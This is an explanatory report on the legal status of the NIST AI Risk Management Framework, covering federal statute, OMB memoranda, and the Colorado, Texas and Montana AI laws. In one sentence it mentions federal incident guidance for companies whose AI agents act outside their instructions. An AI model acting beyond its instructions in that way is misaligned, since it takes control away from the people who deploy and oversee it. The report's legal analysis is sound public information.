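# Is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework legally mandatory?

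## What the framework is and why it is voluntary

The NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guidance document for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 as NIST AI 100-1. Its 42 pages contain a vocabulary for AI risk, a description of what makes an AI system trustworthy, and a long list of outcomes that an organisation can work towards when managing AI risks.

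The AI RMF is voluntary, although people often describe it as something organisations must comply with. A company that ignores it breaks no law unless a separate binding text, such as a statute or contract, obliges the company to use it.

Some sources can give the impression that the framework is mandatory. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, calls it voluntary at the start of an implementation guide, but a few lines later describes alignment with it as "effectively mandatory under Executive Order 14110" for federal contractors and agencies. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, has an "enacted" date and a tag for documents that apply mainly to the private sector. A reader who sees only these labels could mistake the AI RMF for legislation.

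### NIST and the 2020 Act

NIST is a measurement and standards agency and does not regulate AI companies. Its staff calibrate instruments, supply reference materials that laboratories use to check their results, and write technical guidelines.

The AI RMF originates in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). The Act added section 278h-1, on NIST's AI work, to title 15 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (c) directs the head of NIST to develop and periodically update "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" (FindLaw text, current to January 2024). Congress gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to develop the framework, and NIST finished less than four weeks late.

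The word "shall" in the subsection applies to the Director of NIST. Congress required the agency to write a framework without making anyone use it. It also specified that the framework must not require particular information or communications technology products or services.

Elsewhere in the section, Congress authorised NIST to support research, produce data sets, help develop voluntary consensus standards, set up testbeds, and sign contracts and grants. The section gives NIST no power to issue binding rules to AI companies, inspect them, order changes to a system or impose fines. NIST therefore cannot enforce the AI RMF against a company under this section.

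NIST's descriptions of the framework match the statute. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says in its executive summary that "The Framework is intended to be voluntary", and an appendix lists "non-prescriptive" and "law- and regulation-agnostic" among its intended qualities. In the accompanying press release, NIST called it "a guidance document for voluntary use". A NIST fact sheet (2025), issued under a different administration, calls it "a voluntary framework". The OECD's policy database entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), also describes it as non-binding.

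NIST fairly describes the framework as "intended" to be voluntary. The agency can state its own purpose, but it cannot stop a legislature or a customer from requiring someone to use the framework.

### The Core

When people talk about "following" the AI RMF, they mostly mean its second part, the Core. NIST divided the Core into four functions, each with categories and numbered subcategories. The document's tables list 19 categories and 72 subcategories in total.

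| Function | Subject | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | The context of a particular system and the risks it could bring | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing, assessing and tracking those risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding which risks to treat, and how | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

The subcategories describe outcomes in general terms, which matters for the legal question. The outcome in GOVERN 1.6, for example, is that "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", with resources that match "organizational risk priorities". NIST did not specify which systems count, what the inventory should record about each one, how soon an organisation should have it, how often anyone should update it, or who should check it. A ten-person firm that lists its two chatbots in a spreadsheet could reasonably say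 that it has achieved GOVERN 1.6, and so could a bank with a dedicated team and a register of several hundred models. A regulator who wanted to penalise firms for poor inventories would have to write the missing details first.

The flexibility in GOVERN 1.6 is not unusual. Even MEASURE 2.6, on safety, which is probably the subcategory that looks most like a pass mark, relies on a threshold that the organisation sets. Under it, an organisation demonstrates that a system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has acted to reduce it. The organisation determines and documents its own tolerance under MAP 1.5, and NIST states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST advises organisations to follow their sector's existing rules on acceptable risk, and to define a reasonable tolerance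 themselves where no established guidelines exist.

Some passages sound like commands when read out of context. NIST writes that if a system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. It also writes that it is "incumbent on Framework users" to keep applying each function as circumstances change. These are strong recommendations, but neither comes with a penalty or a body to enforce it, and the second is addressed to organisations that have already chosen to use the framework.

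NIST also wrote in the AI RMF that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. Organisations may choose among the Core's categories and subcategories or apply them all. NIST describes the Playbook, an online companion that suggests practical steps for each subcategory, as voluntary too, and organisations can use its suggestions according to their needs and interests.

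Profiles, which adapt the Core to a sector, a technology or a single organisation, are also voluntary. The best known is the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, which NIST released on 26 July 2024 to apply the AI RMF to systems that generate text, images and other content. According to NIST's main web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile can help organisations identify risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them.

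The framework's voluntary status does not exempt AI systems from ordinary law. GOVERN 1.1, the first subcategory in the Core, calls for organisations to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that involve AI. NIST assumed that such requirements exist and come from outside the framework.

### How a voluntary document can acquire legal force

The most direct way to make the framework binding is incorporation by reference, which means naming it in a law or contract that is itself binding. Suppose a hospital buys a system that ranks patients by urgency, and the contract obliges the supplier to keep the inventory that GOVERN 1.6 describes. The supplier then owes the hospital a duty under contract law, and NIST has no part in any dispute about it. Because NIST left the details open, a careful drafter would also specify which systems the inventory must cover and how often the supplier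 must update it. Otherwise the two sides may disagree about what the clause requires.

A legislature can do the same in a statute. The White House can direct federal agencies to use the framework, but that direction binds the agencies, not private companies.

A statute can also name the AI RMF without requiring anyone to use it. One way is to make adherence to the framework an affirmative defence, which is a set of facts that the defendant must prove and that defeats liability even if the violation occurred. If a state attorney general sues a company and proves that its AI system did something the statute forbids, the company can still win by proving that it adhered to the AI RMF. A company that ignores the framework does not break the law by doing so, but it cannot use this defence if it violates another part of the law.

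Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Incentives or Obligations?*, finds several of these techniques in state law. Texas offers an affirmative defence, and Montana has a narrow requirement for AI in critical infrastructure. California requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards, but they may answer that they do not. Colorado's SB 24-205, which many guides still cite as the leading example, never took effect because the legislature repealed and replaced it in May 2026.

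Courts can also give the framework legal weight without a statute. In a negligence case, the question is usually whether the defendant took reasonable care, and judges often let the parties show what recognised guidelines recommended. A claimant could cite the AI RMF as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a defendant could cite its use of the framework as evidence of care. But this evidence wouldn't bind the court, which could find that a company took reasonable care without using the framework, or that it was careless despite using it.

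Fryc goes further, writing that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care and that such frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements". The evidence for the first claim is weak, because the two negligence decisions Fryc quotes date from 2000 and 2012, and NIST didn't publish the AI RMF until 2023. The decisions do show that courts admit voluntary standards as evidence, so it is plausible that a court will one day treat the AI RMF the same way. On the second claim, a company may have excellent reasons to adopt the framework before anyone sues it, but that does not mean it has a legal duty to do so.

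### The revision and the change of name

Anyone who names the AI RMF in a contract or law now has to decide which version they mean. According to a notice above the framework's online *Executive Summary*, NIST is working on a revised version, and the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

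Some of the affected text is in the Core. The whole GOVERN 3 category gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and MAP 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. The Core's closest match for climate change is MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. If NIST deletes any of these, the Core will no longer have 19 categories and 72 subcategories. A contract that specifies "AI RMF 1.0" would keep the 2023 wording, but one that adds "as amended" would include changes that neither party has read yet.

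NIST did not appear to have finished revising the framework by early December 2026. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that version 2.0 is out, but NIST still offers version 1.0 for download and notes beside it that this version is being revised. Under NIST's numbering scheme, a minor revision would become 1.1, and only a major one would become 2.0. On 7 April 2026, NIST also released a concept note, an early outline, for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators towards practices "to consider".

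An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 has added to the confusion by replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. *AI by any other name?*, a commentary by the lawyer Dickey published the day after the signing, likewise concludes that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now.

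The framework has kept its title so far. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated under the new name on 30 September 2026, still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". New publications use the new term, including the incident management report announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The revised framework may well use it too, but a new title would not affect its legal status, because the 2020 Act would still call for a voluntary framework.

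NIST's other new guidance under the SI label is also voluntary. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which advises companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions. Its first sentence describes all ten practices as voluntary, including the one headed "Notify Government", which out of context looks like a reporting duty.

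## What state laws say: Colorado, Texas and Montana

Colorado, Texas and Montana have each named a NIST document in a statute that applies to private companies. None required companies to follow the document, and Colorado has since removed all its references to NIST.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Role of the NIST document | If a company ignores NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Replaced before any enforcement | Developers and deployers of AI used in major decisions about consumers | One benchmark for a deployer's risk programme, and part of one route to a defence | No violation if the company used an equivalent framework |
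| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers of AI used in major decisions about consumers | None | Nothing |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone who does business in Texas, or develops or deploys AI there | A condition on one of several protections from liability | No penalty, but one protection may be out of reach |
| Montana SB 212 (2025) | In force | Deployers of certain AI that controls critical infrastructure | One of several frameworks to consider when writing a risk policy | No violation if the company considered another recognised framework |

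### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, race, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. A landlord that used AI to screen tenants would have been a deployer, and the company that built the tool a developer. Both would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination.

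The deployer would also have needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the guidance in the latest AI RMF, in ISO/IEC 42001 (a certifiable international standard for AI management systems) or in another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The attorney general could designate further frameworks. Whether a programme was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data.

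The programme was therefore compulsory, but the AI RMF was only one of the standards for judging it. The landlord could have based its programme on ISO/IEC 42001 instead. If it had chosen the AI RMF, it could have left out subcategories that made little sense for a business of its size, provided that the result was reasonable. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the programme if they met several other conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Developers did not need a programme. Their main duties were to give deployers documentation, publish a summary of their high-risk systems and report discrimination risks to the attorney general.

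A deployer that met all its duties, including the programme, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption with evidence.

The affirmative defence was harder to obtain. A company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation, and that it had done so through feedback it encouraged, adversarial testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" a framework. The legislature joined the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and" here, but with "or" in the programme duty. A company could instead rely on another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or on one the attorney general had designated.

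A landlord that followed only the AI RMF would therefore have had trouble using the defence, and one that followed both documents but never fixed the violation could not have used it. The company had the burden of proof. It isn't obvious how it would have proved "compliance" with the AI RMF, which has no pass mark, though the attorney general had the power to write rules on the point. The defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, so a landlord could not have used it against a rejected tenant who sued under an ordinary discrimination law.

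Summaries of the defence vary in quality. The Colorado General Assembly's own summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists both framework compliance and measures to discover and correct violations. The summary from IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material, also includes the condition about correcting violations. *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes the presumptions and the defence together as "strong safe harbors", which overstates the protection from a defence with this many conditions.

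### How Colorado replaced it

The duties in SB 24-205 were originally due to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after lawmakers could not agree on amendments in a special session, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general to prevent enforcement (Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026). The US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*).

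Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days later. Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or ISO. It does not require a risk programme, and it drops the old affirmative defence. From 1 January 2027, developers must give deployers documentation about a system's intended uses, training data and limitations. Deployers must tell consumers when they use AI in an important decision. If the decision goes against the consumer, deployers must explain the AI's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable. A second article from Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, compares the two laws in a table and lists "None" for governance duties under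 the new one. As a practical step, the firm suggests keeping an inventory of AI systems, because a company needs to know which systems it uses to notify consumers about them. A company could do this without using the AI RMF.

If the attorney general thinks a violation of the new law can be cured, the company usually gets 60 days to cure it before the attorney general can sue. This cure period doesn't depend on any framework, and companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly don't get it. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

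ArentFox Schiff also writes that Colorado scrapped the 2024 act before it could take effect. That is right in practice, but most of SB 26-189, including the repeal, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so someone could argue that the 2024 text remained law after 30 June 2026. Even if that were correct, it would not help a company that wanted to use the old defence, because the defence applied only in an action by the attorney general, which the court order prevents. The attorney general has also said he does not intend to enforce either law until he has finished writing rules, according to the legal news site LawFuel.

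The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also covers SB 26-189. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported in October that enforcement was still on hold and that the attorney general would hold a rulemaking hearing on 26 October. The legislature told the attorney general to write rules on what deployers disclose after an adverse decision and on consumers' rights to correction and human review. Neither subject calls for a risk management framework, so the rules seem unlikely to bring the AI RMF back.

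Some older compliance guides have not been updated for SB 26-189. TrustArc's *Colorado AI Law SB24-205 Compliance Guide* links the 2024 act to the AI RMF's "compliance philosophy" and gives 30 June 2026 as the start of enforcement. Other sources that cite Colorado as proof that the framework has legal force may also be outdated.

### Texas: one clause and two readings

Now that Colorado's defence is gone, Texas has the most important state provision on a NIST framework. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state.

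Most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent. A company may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. Other provisions deal with sexual deepfakes, government social scoring and disclosure by public agencies and health care providers. The legislature did not require private companies to run a risk programme or adopt a framework. It also set up an AI council but barred it from issuing binding rules or guidance.

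NIST appears in section 552.105(e), which lists situations in which a court may not hold a defendant liable. One is that somebody else used the defendant's system in a prohibited way. The other is that the defendant "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of these:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial or red-team testing;
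- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with a suitable framework.

In the last item, the legislature named the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, not AI RMF 1.0. It also accepted any other nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI, which very probably includes both the AI RMF itself and ISO/IEC 42001. For a company whose AI scores loan applications, either would be a more natural choice than a profile about generated text and images.

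On a literal reading, complying with a framework is a defence only if the defendant also discovered the violation through an internal review. A defendant that discovered the violation through red-team testing or outside feedback doesn't need to have complied with one.

Some law-firm summaries present the clause more broadly, as a defence for any company that substantially complies with a recognised framework. The clumsy wording could explain this, since the condition about NIST comes first and "an internal review process" appears only at the end of a long sentence. A company could also point out that the legislature wanted courts to construe the act broadly, partly to advance responsible AI development. A defence for companies that manage their risks well would serve that purpose.

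The literal reading is still stronger. The broad reading makes the words "an internal review process" redundant and gives no effect to "discovers a violation", the phrase that introduces the whole list. Colorado's 2024 act also supports the literal reading, because the items in its similar list (feedback, adversarial testing and internal review) were all plainly ways of finding a violation. A company should not rely on the broad reading unless a court decision or an attorney general's opinion adopts it.

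Other parts of the clause are unclear on either reading. Colorado's defence required a company to discover and cure the violation, whereas section 552.105(e) mentions only discovery. The legislature did not define "substantially complies" or specify whether the company must discover the violation before the attorney general does. It also did not call the clause an "affirmative defence", although Fryc's analysis and many others do.

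Suppose a manager at a recruitment agency in Dallas secretly sets its AI screening tool to reject everyone over 50, and a court would treat this as intentional discrimination by the agency. The attorney general sends the agency a notice on 1 March 2027 and cannot sue before 30 April, the 60th day after the notice. If the agency cures the violation before then, documents the cure in a written statement and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue at all. The agency can take these steps without following any framework.

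If the agency does not cure the violation and the court decides that it was curable, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000. If the court decides that it was uncurable, perhaps because other people filled the jobs long ago, the penalty is $80,000 to $200,000. A continuing violation can add $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The table shows the outcome for a single uncurable violation, excluding daily penalties.

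| How the agency discovered the violation | Complied with a recognised framework? | Literal reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Yes | Not liable | Not liable |
| Internal review | No | $80,000 to $200,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Red-team testing | No | Not liable | Not liable |
| Attorney general's notice | Yes | $80,000 to $200,000 | Not liable |
| Attorney general's notice | No | $80,000 to $200,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |

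The last two rows are correct only if the attorney general's notice does not itself count as "feedback" from a person who believes a violation has occurred. The literal wording might cover the notice, but a court is unlikely to read it that way. The attorney general has to send a notice before every lawsuit, so that reading would let every defendant escape liability.

The act has no penalty for failing to adopt a framework, so an agency that ignores NIST but follows the act's rules owes nothing. The framework could still be useful in an investigation. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's data, known limitations, performance metrics and monitoring. A company that has worked through the Generative AI Profile will probably have much of this on file. Otherwise, it may have to compile the information quickly.

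### Montana: a duty to consider

Of the three states, Montana comes closest to a mandate that is in force, although its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), also known as SB 212, mainly limits government. The act protects people's right to own and use computing resources, and allows the state to impose only restrictions that are necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Section 4 of the act places a duty on private operators. When a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer "shall develop a risk management policy" after deploying it. The policy must be reasonable and must consider the guidance and standards in the latest AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework. A plan the deployer has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

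The bill refers to the ISO/IEC standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", evidently a mistake for 42001. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), in the official Montana Code Annotated, contains the same error. It probably makes little difference, since ISO/IEC 42001 would qualify as another recognised framework.

A deployer must consider guidance, but it can meet this duty without doing what the guidance recommends. Suppose a utility uses AI to help run a power station that falls under section 4. Its staff read GOVERN 1.6, the AI RMF outcome on keeping an inventory of AI systems, and decide that a separate inventory would add nothing because the utility has only one such system. They write down the reason. The utility meets the duty as long as its policy as a whole is reasonable. It could also have considered another recognised framework instead of the AI RMF. If it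 had neither a policy nor a federal plan, it would break the law by lacking a policy, not by failing to follow NIST.

The scope of the duty is also uncertain. Montana's act defines critical AI as a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but does not define "consequential decision". In Colorado's 2024 act, the term meant decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. A system that controls turbines does not make such decisions. A Montana court would presumably read the term more broadly, because otherwise section 4 would cover almost nothing.

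The legislature set no deadline for the policy, no penalty for failing to write one and no procedure for checking it. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, an earlier version of the bill also required operators to be able to disable the AI's control of a facility and return it to human control within a reasonable time. Lawmakers removed that requirement and kept only the risk policy. However, they declared that the state has a compelling interest in making sure such facilities develop a policy, which would help Montana defend a stricter rule if it ever passed one.

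### Laws on large AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 probably add to the confusion, because people often discuss them in terms of "frameworks". Here, the word usually means a safety plan that a large AI developer writes for its own models and publishes. A law that requires developers to publish such a plan does not require them to follow the AI RMF, even if they borrow from NIST when writing it. California's disclosure rule on standards does not require developers to use any, so a developer that names the AI RMF in its plan does so by choice.

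## What federal agencies have been told to do

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, never told federal agencies in general to use the AI RMF. M-24-10, a memorandum to agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), only encouraged them to draw on it. Neither document is still in force. Many guides describe the framework as voluntary for companies but mandatory for federal agencies, and they usually cite one of these documents as the reason.

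| Document | What became of it | What it meant for agencies' use of the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No general duty to use the framework |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (2023 and 2024 bills) | Congress never passed it | Would have made use compulsory |
| OMB memorandum M-24-10 (March 2024) | OMB replaced it in April 2025 | One of several sources that OMB encouraged agencies to draw on |
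| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Replaced M-24-10 | No mention of the framework |

NeuralTrust's guide, which relies on the order, makes this error. In another guide, Jackson, a cloud security architect, claims that agencies "are mandated to use the AI RMF through executive orders" but doesn't name the orders. Jackson updated the guide in February 2026, more than a year after Trump revoked Biden's order. Elsewhere on the same page, Jackson attributes the mandate to Congress, but the 2020 Act only told NIST to write the framework.

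*NIST AI RMF 1.0*, by the software vendor Attestix, says agencies "are required to align with" the framework under memorandum M-24-10. In the next paragraph, it calls the framework "voluntary guidance, not a regulation".

### What Executive Order 14110 said

Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions the AI RMF several times. The main instructions went to NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and OMB.

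NIST had to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI within 270 days, according to the law firm Brownstein's chart *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. NIST released the companion, called the Generative AI Profile, on the last day of that period. The instruction did not oblige anyone to use the profile.

The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work the AI RMF, as appropriate, into safety and security guidelines for companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Within another 240 days, the president's national security adviser and the director of OMB had to coordinate steps to make those guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory through regulation or other means.

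This plan could have made parts of the AI RMF binding on private companies. The department published its guidelines in April 2024 and organised them around the framework's four functions. The 240-day period ended in late December, and there is no sign that any agency had made the guidelines mandatory by the time Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order alone could not have bound a power company. A regulator would have needed authority from Congress to impose the guidelines, and would normally have had to propose a rule and take public comments first.

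Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing senior officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the old order (Federal Register (2025)).

Biden's instruction to OMB is probably the main reason the framework seems mandatory. It required OMB to issue guidance setting minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Biden listed several practices, including data quality checks and continuous monitoring, and described them as derived from the AI RMF and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Some ideas from the framework could therefore become compulsory for agencies, but only if OMB included them in its guidance.

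### M-24-10: what agencies had to do

OMB issued that guidance on 28 March 2024 as M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). Section 5(c) set out the minimum practices. Agencies had to apply them to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI by 1 December 2024, "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance". OMB could grant an extension of up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive individual practices for a particular system.

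Agencies had to follow nine practices for both kinds of AI. These included assessing a system's likely impact, testing it in realistic conditions, having someone independent of its development review it, and monitoring it in use. Rights-impacting AI required six more, such as notifying people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

The same section mentions the AI RMF but doesn't require agencies to use it. Young wrote that the practices were an initial baseline and that agencies must also identify and address further risks specific to their own uses. To fill any gaps, agencies "are encouraged to promote and to incorporate, as appropriate, additional best practices". Young listed the AI RMF as one possible source of these, alongside the Blueprint, international standards and a set of principles for employers.

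For example, an agency that used AI to decide applications for veterans' benefits complied with section 5(c) if its staff carried out all the minimum practices and dealt with the other risks they identified, even if nobody there had consulted the AI RMF. The agency still had to notify applicants whom the system turned down, even if its staff had worked through all 72 of the framework's subcategories, unless it had a waiver or an exception applied.

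Some commenters on the draft memorandum asked OMB to incorporate the AI RMF and the OECD's AI principles. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that section 5(c) "encourages" agencies to supplement the baseline with practices from NIST and other reputable organisations. OMB's decision to keep the framework as a recommendation despite this direct request is strong evidence against Attestix's reading.

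M-24-10 also encouraged agencies to put risk management requirements into their contracts for generative AI, including relevant NIST standards "as appropriate". A vendor would have had to meet such requirements only if an agency put them in its contract.

Some of what agencies had to do matches the AI RMF. For example, most had to keep an inventory of their AI uses, which is also the outcome in GOVERN 1.6. But that duty comes from the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 statute, and from OMB's instructions, not from the AI RMF.

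M-24-10 remained in effect after Executive Order 14110 was revoked, because OMB had also issued the memorandum under two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. Agencies still had to follow it until OMB withdrew it.

### M-25-21: the framework disappears

On 3 April 2025, OMB's new director replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo merged the two earlier categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets federal benefits.

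Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for problems
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer human review and appeals where appropriate
- give users and the public a way to send feedback where appropriate

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had done so. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI for that purpose. Waivers are still possible, and small pilot projects are exempt. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that the new memorandum resembles the old one in parts but is more flexible and leaves more to each agency.

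M-25-21 does not mention the AI RMF or NIST, even in its footnotes. It keeps the statement from M-24-10 that the practices are an initial baseline, but omits the list of outside sources that followed. It still encourages agencies to develop their own practices.

An agency can therefore still choose to use the AI RMF. A department's internal policy can require staff to complete an AI RMF assessment before they launch a system. That duty comes from the department's policy, so staff at another department may not have it.

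Two other OMB memoranda on AI, M-25-22 from the same day and M-26-04 from December 2025, concern the AI that agencies buy, so they matter mainly for contracts. OMB could make the AI RMF compulsory for agencies in a future memorandum. Anyone who says it already has should be able to cite the memorandum and clause.

### The bills that would have created a duty

On 10 January 2024, four House members from both parties announced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024, which would have required federal agencies to use the AI RMF, except for national security systems (Holistic AI). Congress passed neither this bill nor an earlier version from 2023 before its term ended on 3 January 2025, so both lapsed.

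A bill has no legal force until it becomes law, so a page that cites this one as the source of a duty is wrong. The bill is some evidence that no such duty existed in January 2024, since its sponsors would have had less reason to propose a requirement that agencies already had to meet. This evidence is weak by itself, because legislators sometimes write an existing policy into a statute so that a later president can't revoke it. The wording of M-24-10, which OMB issued two months later, is much better evidence.

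Most bills lapse without a vote, often because Congress runs out of time or has other priorities, so this bill's failure does not show that Congress opposed the idea either.

### The other RMF

Some of the confusion may come from the name, because NIST also has an older Risk Management Framework that agencies do have to use. It covers the security and privacy of information systems, and government staff and contractors often call it "the RMF".

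NIST describes this older framework in Special Publication (SP) 800-37, whose current edition dates from 2018. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes agencies responsible for protecting their systems, and an OMB policy, Circular A-130, requires them to apply the RMF. An agency decides how much harm a security failure in a system could cause, then selects, installs and checks suitable safeguards. A senior official reviews the remaining risk and decides whether to grant an "authorization to operate", without which the agency should not run the system.

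| | AI RMF | RMF for information systems |
|---|---|---|
| Document | NIST AI 100-1 | NIST SP 800-37 |
| Subject | Risks from AI, such as unsafe, unreliable or biased results | Security and privacy risks of information systems |
| Structure | Four functions: govern, map, measure, manage | Seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize, monitor |
| Legal basis | The 2020 Act, which told NIST to write a voluntary framework | FISMA and OMB Circular A-130 |
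| Audience | Any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI | Mainly federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them |
| Compulsory for agencies? | No | Yes |

Both frameworks can apply to the same AI system. Suppose the agency that handles veterans' benefits uses AI on a government server to screen benefit applications. Under SP 800-37, its security staff check, among other things, whether an intruder could read or alter those applications. The system could pass that check and still wrongly reject many eligible veterans, a kind of problem the AI RMF is meant to help with. The agency needs the security authorization by law and also has to follow OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI, but using the AI RMF is optional.

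OMB has kept security authorization separate from its AI requirements. In a footnote to M-25-21, Vought wrote that the process for accepting the risk of an AI use "is separate from, and does not supersede" the authorization process. In another footnote, he reminded agencies that AI systems still need authorization under Circular A-130. In 2024, some commenters wanted OMB to check its AI requirements through FedRAMP, the government's security authorization programme for cloud services. OMB declined because the two have "fundamentally different purposes".

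M-24-10 may have added slightly to the confusion between the AI RMF and the security RMF, because it told officials to use existing procedures, such as security authorization, to enforce the AI practices where possible. A contractor who heard that a new AI tool had to "go through the RMF" could easily have thought this meant the AI RMF. It isn't clear how often this happens, and such confusion doesn't fully explain the three guides above, which refer to executive orders or M-24-10 rather than to information security law. When someone says "the RMF" is mandatory, asking for the document number would show which framework they mean.

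### Bank examiners

In autumn 2026, a federal bank regulator gave its examiners a guide to banks' use of AI. The regulator calls AI "super intelligence", in line with the September order. The guide covers sixteen areas, including data governance, testing and outside vendors, and examiners may use it to decide what to look at. The regulator expects banks to control AI risks under their "risk management framework", meaning each bank's own system for managing risk, not the AI RMF.

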